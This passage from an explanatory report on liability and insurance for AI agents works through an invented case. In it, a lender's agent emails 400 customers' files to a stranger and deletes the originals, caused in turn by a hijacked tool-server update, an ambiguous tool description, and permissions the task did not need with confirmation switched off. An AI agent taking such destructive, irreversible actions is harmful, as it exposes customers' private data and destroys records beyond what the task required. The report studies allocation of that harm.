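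The AI LEAD Act would help most where the model or the host application is at fault. It would help less where the fault lies in an ordinary tool server, which might not count as an AI system. It also leaves unclear how much a firm can change an agent before the firm counts as a modifier. Adding a sixth tool server could be routine use or a substantial modification, and the EU's AI Act creates the same uncertainty.

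Either proposal will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, and the AI LEAD Act would need a new lead sponsor because Durbin did not seek re-election in 2026.

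## How would the loss from one failed action be divided?

None of the lawsuits so far has required a court to divide one loss among a model provider, a host maker, a server author and the organisation that deployed the agent. The following case and all its figures are invented.

A consumer lender in Germany builds an agent to assess loan applicants. The agent uses a commercial model, a commercial host application and a free, open-source tool server for documents. A volunteer publishes the server, and the lender runs it on its own computers. All the software came out in 2027, and the lender starts using the agent in January 2028, a month after the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply. In March, the agent sends 400 customers' files to a stranger and deletes the originals.

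The lender loses €180,000. It spends €80,000 on rebuilding the files and €55,000 on investigating the failure and notifying customers, and it loses €45,000 in profit on loans it could not make. The files included household records, such as rent receipts, that customers had uploaded without keeping copies. Customers spend €100 each to restore these records, or €40,000 in all, which brings the total loss to €220,000. The lender pays the model provider and the host maker €2,000 a month each, and each contract caps liability at twelve months' fees, or €24,000.

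The case has three versions with different causes. The word "unsettled" marks each step where the law gives no clear answer.

### What the lender faces in every version

The lender built the agent and uses it under its own name to judge creditworthiness, so under the AI Act it is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. It has to correct the system and answer for it to a national authority, normally its financial supervisor if it has one. It also has to report the leak to the data protection authority. It must also file a serious-incident report under the AI Act if a leak of personal data counts as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, which is unsettled.

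The model provider answers to the EU's AI Office for its model. The host maker must have a written agreement to help the lender comply, but the volunteer is exempt from making one.

Customers can always sue the lender under the GDPR. They may also be able to sue it as the manufacturer of a defective agent, but it is unsettled whether assembling bought parts for its own use counts as developing a product. Product liability law also excludes data used professionally. The customers kept the rent receipts as private papers, while the lender used them in a loan file, and it is unsettled which use a court would consider. Customers might also claim for distress. An award of €100 each would add €40,000, which the calculations below leave out.

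The lender has to rely on its contracts and ordinary national law to recover its own €180,000 loss, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover companies' losses.

### Version one: a malicious update

A thief steals the volunteer's password and publishes a version of the server that sends out and then deletes every file it opens. The lender's computers install the update automatically.

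The volunteer can withdraw the bad version, though probably only custom requires it, and the registry can remove it as malware. The lender has to uninstall that version and replace any exposed passwords. The model and the host application need no repair unless a court or regulator decides that the application should have isolated the server from the lender's other files, which is still unsettled.

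The thief is liable to everyone but has disappeared. The Directive does not cover the volunteer, and a negligence claim over a badly protected password would be novel, with the law unsettled. That leaves the lender as the obvious defendant. It could argue that it was not responsible for a theft from someone else, but it let an untested update run on its customers' private papers.

The lender probably recovers nothing, because neither of its suppliers broke a promise. If it compensates the customers, it bears €180,000 + €40,000 = €220,000. If it proves that it was in no way responsible, and the Directive doesn't cover the records, the customers bear their own €40,000 loss and the lender bears €180,000.

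### Version two: an ambiguous description

Here the server's code is sound. The volunteer described one of its tools as one that "releases completed files", meaning that it emails a file to the last outside address used and deletes the local copy. The model takes "release" to mean closing an application, and picks this tool instead of the one for archiving.

The volunteer could fix the description in five minutes but has no clear legal duty to do so. The lender has to block the tool or test it properly before the agent runs again. The model provider could train its model to ask about unclear wording, but a single customer can't normally make the provider do that.

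Besides the lender, the customers could try suing the model provider or the host maker under the Directive. They would have to show that choosing the wrong tool made the model defective, or that the host application was unsafe because it let an agent delete files without keeping a copy. Both points are unsettled. The contractual caps wouldn't apply to the customers, so a model provider that lost would owe them the full €40,000. If the provider's contract contained an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's 2025 business terms, it could then ask the lender to repay that amount.

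The lender's claim against the model provider is weak, since the usual terms make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs. Even if the claim succeeded up to the €24,000 cap, the lender would still bear €180,000 − €24,000 = €156,000, about 87% of its own loss. A second successful claim, against the host maker, would reduce this to €132,000, or 73%. If the lender has also compensated the customers, it would bear €196,000 after the first claim and €172,000 after both.

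The usual exclusion of lost data and profits would make no difference, because the €55,000 spent on the investigation and notices already exceeds both caps combined. A cap might not apply if the supplier had been grossly negligent, but this is unsettled and depends on the contract's wording and governing law.

### Version three: permissions the task did not need

The server is sound and its descriptions are clear. The agent needed only to read files, but the lender also gave it permission to send and delete them, and turned off confirmation prompts because they slowed people down. When an employee asks the agent to clear a backlog, the model sends the files away and deletes them.

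The lender can make the main repair in an afternoon by removing the two permissions and turning confirmation back on. It is also in the most trouble with regulators, because the AI Act requires human oversight and the GDPR requires adequate security. If the lender is a small company with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine for breaching its duties as a provider under the AI Act is 3% of turnover, or €300,000, which is more than everyone's losses combined.

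The customers should have little difficulty with a GDPR claim against the lender. They could also argue that the host application should have kept a recoverable copy even with confirmation off, but that point is unsettled, and they have little reason to attempt the harder claim if the lender can pay. The lender will probably recover none of the €220,000 from its suppliers because, although the model made a mistake, the lender had removed the precautions that would have made it harmless.

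### If the server is a paid product

Now suppose a company sells the tool server for €500 a month and caps its liability at twelve months' fees, or €6,000. In version one, the thief steals this company's password instead of a volunteer's.

The seller has to repair its product and report the attack under the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act also requires it to have a written agreement with the lender, though it is unsettled whether the seller can be fined for not having one. The thief's role doesn't reduce the seller's liability as a manufacturer, so the customers can claim their €40,000 from the seller if the Directive covers their records. The lender can claim up to €6,000 from the seller under its contract. If both claims succeed in full, the seller bears €46,000 and the lender bears €174,000, about 97% of its own loss.

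The same figures apply to version two if the unclear description makes the server defective, which is unsettled. Nothing changes in version three, because the server did what the lender had allowed it to do.

### If the host maker bundled it

Next, suppose the host maker included the paid server in its application. The server is now within the host maker's control, so the customers can claim the full €40,000 from the host maker. The lender no longer has a contract with the seller, but it can claim up to €24,000 from the host maker if supplying an unsafe component broke the contract between them. The lender again bears €156,000 of the loss, and the host maker has to pay €64,000 before recovering anything from the seller.

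The table divides the €220,000 on the assumption that customers recover in full and that each contract claim mentioned succeeds up to its cap.

| Facts | Lender | Model provider | Host maker | Server author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious update, free server | €220,000 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Ambiguous description, free server, one claim against the model provider | €196,000 | €24,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Unneeded permissions, any of the servers | €220,000 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
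| Malicious update, paid server | €174,000 | €0 | €0 | €46,000 |
| Malicious update, paid server bundled by the host maker | €156,000 | €0 | €64,000 | €0 |

The last two rows also assume that the seller or the host maker bears the customers' whole claim. But the lender may be liable for the same damage, and a court could make it contribute. If the Directive doesn't cover the records, the customers will probably claim from the lender under the GDPR, which would raise the lender's loss to €214,000 in the fourth row and €196,000 in the fifth.

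The lender bears at least 71% of the total in all of these outcomes. Changing who supplies the server mainly affects the customers' €40,000, and most of the loss is the lender's own.

### Whose insurance would respond?

An insurer might bear the lender's remaining loss. Standard business policies have often covered AI losses because nothing in them mentioned AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

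*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes three AI exclusions. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy form for a company's products and completed work.

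These exclusions probably matter less to the lender than to a hospital whose agent changes a drug dose. General liability policies mainly cover injury and physical damage, and ISO began removing coverage for data and cyber losses from them long before it turned to AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

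The products exclusion could apply to a seller's tool server even if the server contains no AI model. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) applies to injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI and does not require the AI to belong to the insured company. If such a server converts a drug dose wrongly, the insurer could refuse to pay because someone else's model called the server. The seller would reply that the injury arose from an ordinary arithmetic bug, and the question is unsettled.

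Exclusions in professional policies could hurt the lender more. The insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including cover for professional errors. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a law firm's presentation to the Lloyd's market in London, includes a specimen clause that excludes claims arising from the actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". The clause also excludes claims over poor AI policies or training. A professional policy with that clause would pay for none of the three versions, but the market hasn't adopted it as a standard clause.

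It is unclear how often businesses' policies contain such exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. In July, someone who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A German lender may also have better choices in Europe, since Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are moving towards express AI cover.

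#### The lender's existing policies

The lender's cyber policy is the most likely to pay for the malicious update. Most cyber policies are designed for a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). In the other two versions there is no attacker, and the agent uses access that the lender deliberately gave it. Some insurers may not treat an agent's costly decision as a cyber event. Most insurers are clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions, so the lender should ask whether a policy covers such decisions before buying it.

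Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan explain that an insurer providing professional cover may be willing to cover a person's failure to notice a language model's error, but not a fault in the insured firm's own systems. Because confirmation was off, nobody at the lender was in a position to notice the error. The lender could argue that switching confirmation off was itself a human error, but an insurer might answer that this was a decision about how to configure a system.

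The same lawyers warn that it may be unclear whether repeated errors by an AI tool count as one claim or many. Suppose the lender must pay the first €5,000 of each claim itself (the deductible). If the customers' losses count as one claim, the insurer pays €40,000 − €5,000 = €35,000. If they count as 400 claims of €100, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

#### Policies written for agents

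In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. The policy can cover a business's own losses and other people's claims against it, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*. It applies, for example, if an AI tool goes beyond what the business allowed it to do, skips an approval step, reveals data it had no permission to share or generates unsafe output.

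The German lender couldn't buy this policy, but a European equivalent would suit version two, where the model chose a tool that exposed private files. It would fit version three less well, because the agent stayed within its permissions and the lender had switched off the approval requirement. The lender would have to argue that the agent's permission to send files didn't cover sending these files to a stranger. Insurers would presumably want to know about those settings before selling the policy, and Cowbell assesses how much authority a customer's AI tools have.

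Other specialist products would help less. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level, and one disastrous action among thousands of good ones might not lower the average enough to trigger a payment. AXA XL offers an AI addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own models, but CSIS notes that it doesn't cover users of outside services. The lender built its own agent but bought access to the model, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

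#### The suppliers' policies

A supplier's insurance might pay instead. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has insured the actions of agents its customers deploy, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The cover is tied to a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's policies are meant to cover customers as well as vendors.

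Ordinary liability insurance pays only what the insured company owes. If the host maker's contract caps what it owes the lender at €24,000, a policy worth millions doesn't entitle the lender to more unless the lender is also insured under it. The volunteer is unlikely to have any business insurance.

Insurers may also disagree about which of them should pay. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC expects businesses to blame an agent's developer, and developers to blame the customer for setting it up badly or giving it too much access. AIUC sells specialist cover and benefits from such warnings, but both sides would have plausible arguments in versions two and three. The lender's insurer would need the tool descriptions and consent records to answer those arguments.

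Finally, suppose the lender has an insurance policy covering AI agents, with a €10,000 deductible, and the insurer accepts the whole €220,000 loss. The insurer pays €210,000 and takes over the lender's claims against its suppliers, which are still subject to the liability caps. One claim succeeds and recovers €24,000, reducing the insurer's loss to €186,000.

An insurer in that position has a strong reason to require confirmation and narrow permissions before it sells the policy, but cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In research that CSIS cites, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the technology policy researcher Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. A lender that had switched off confirmation might still find an insurer that would cover it without asking about confirmation.
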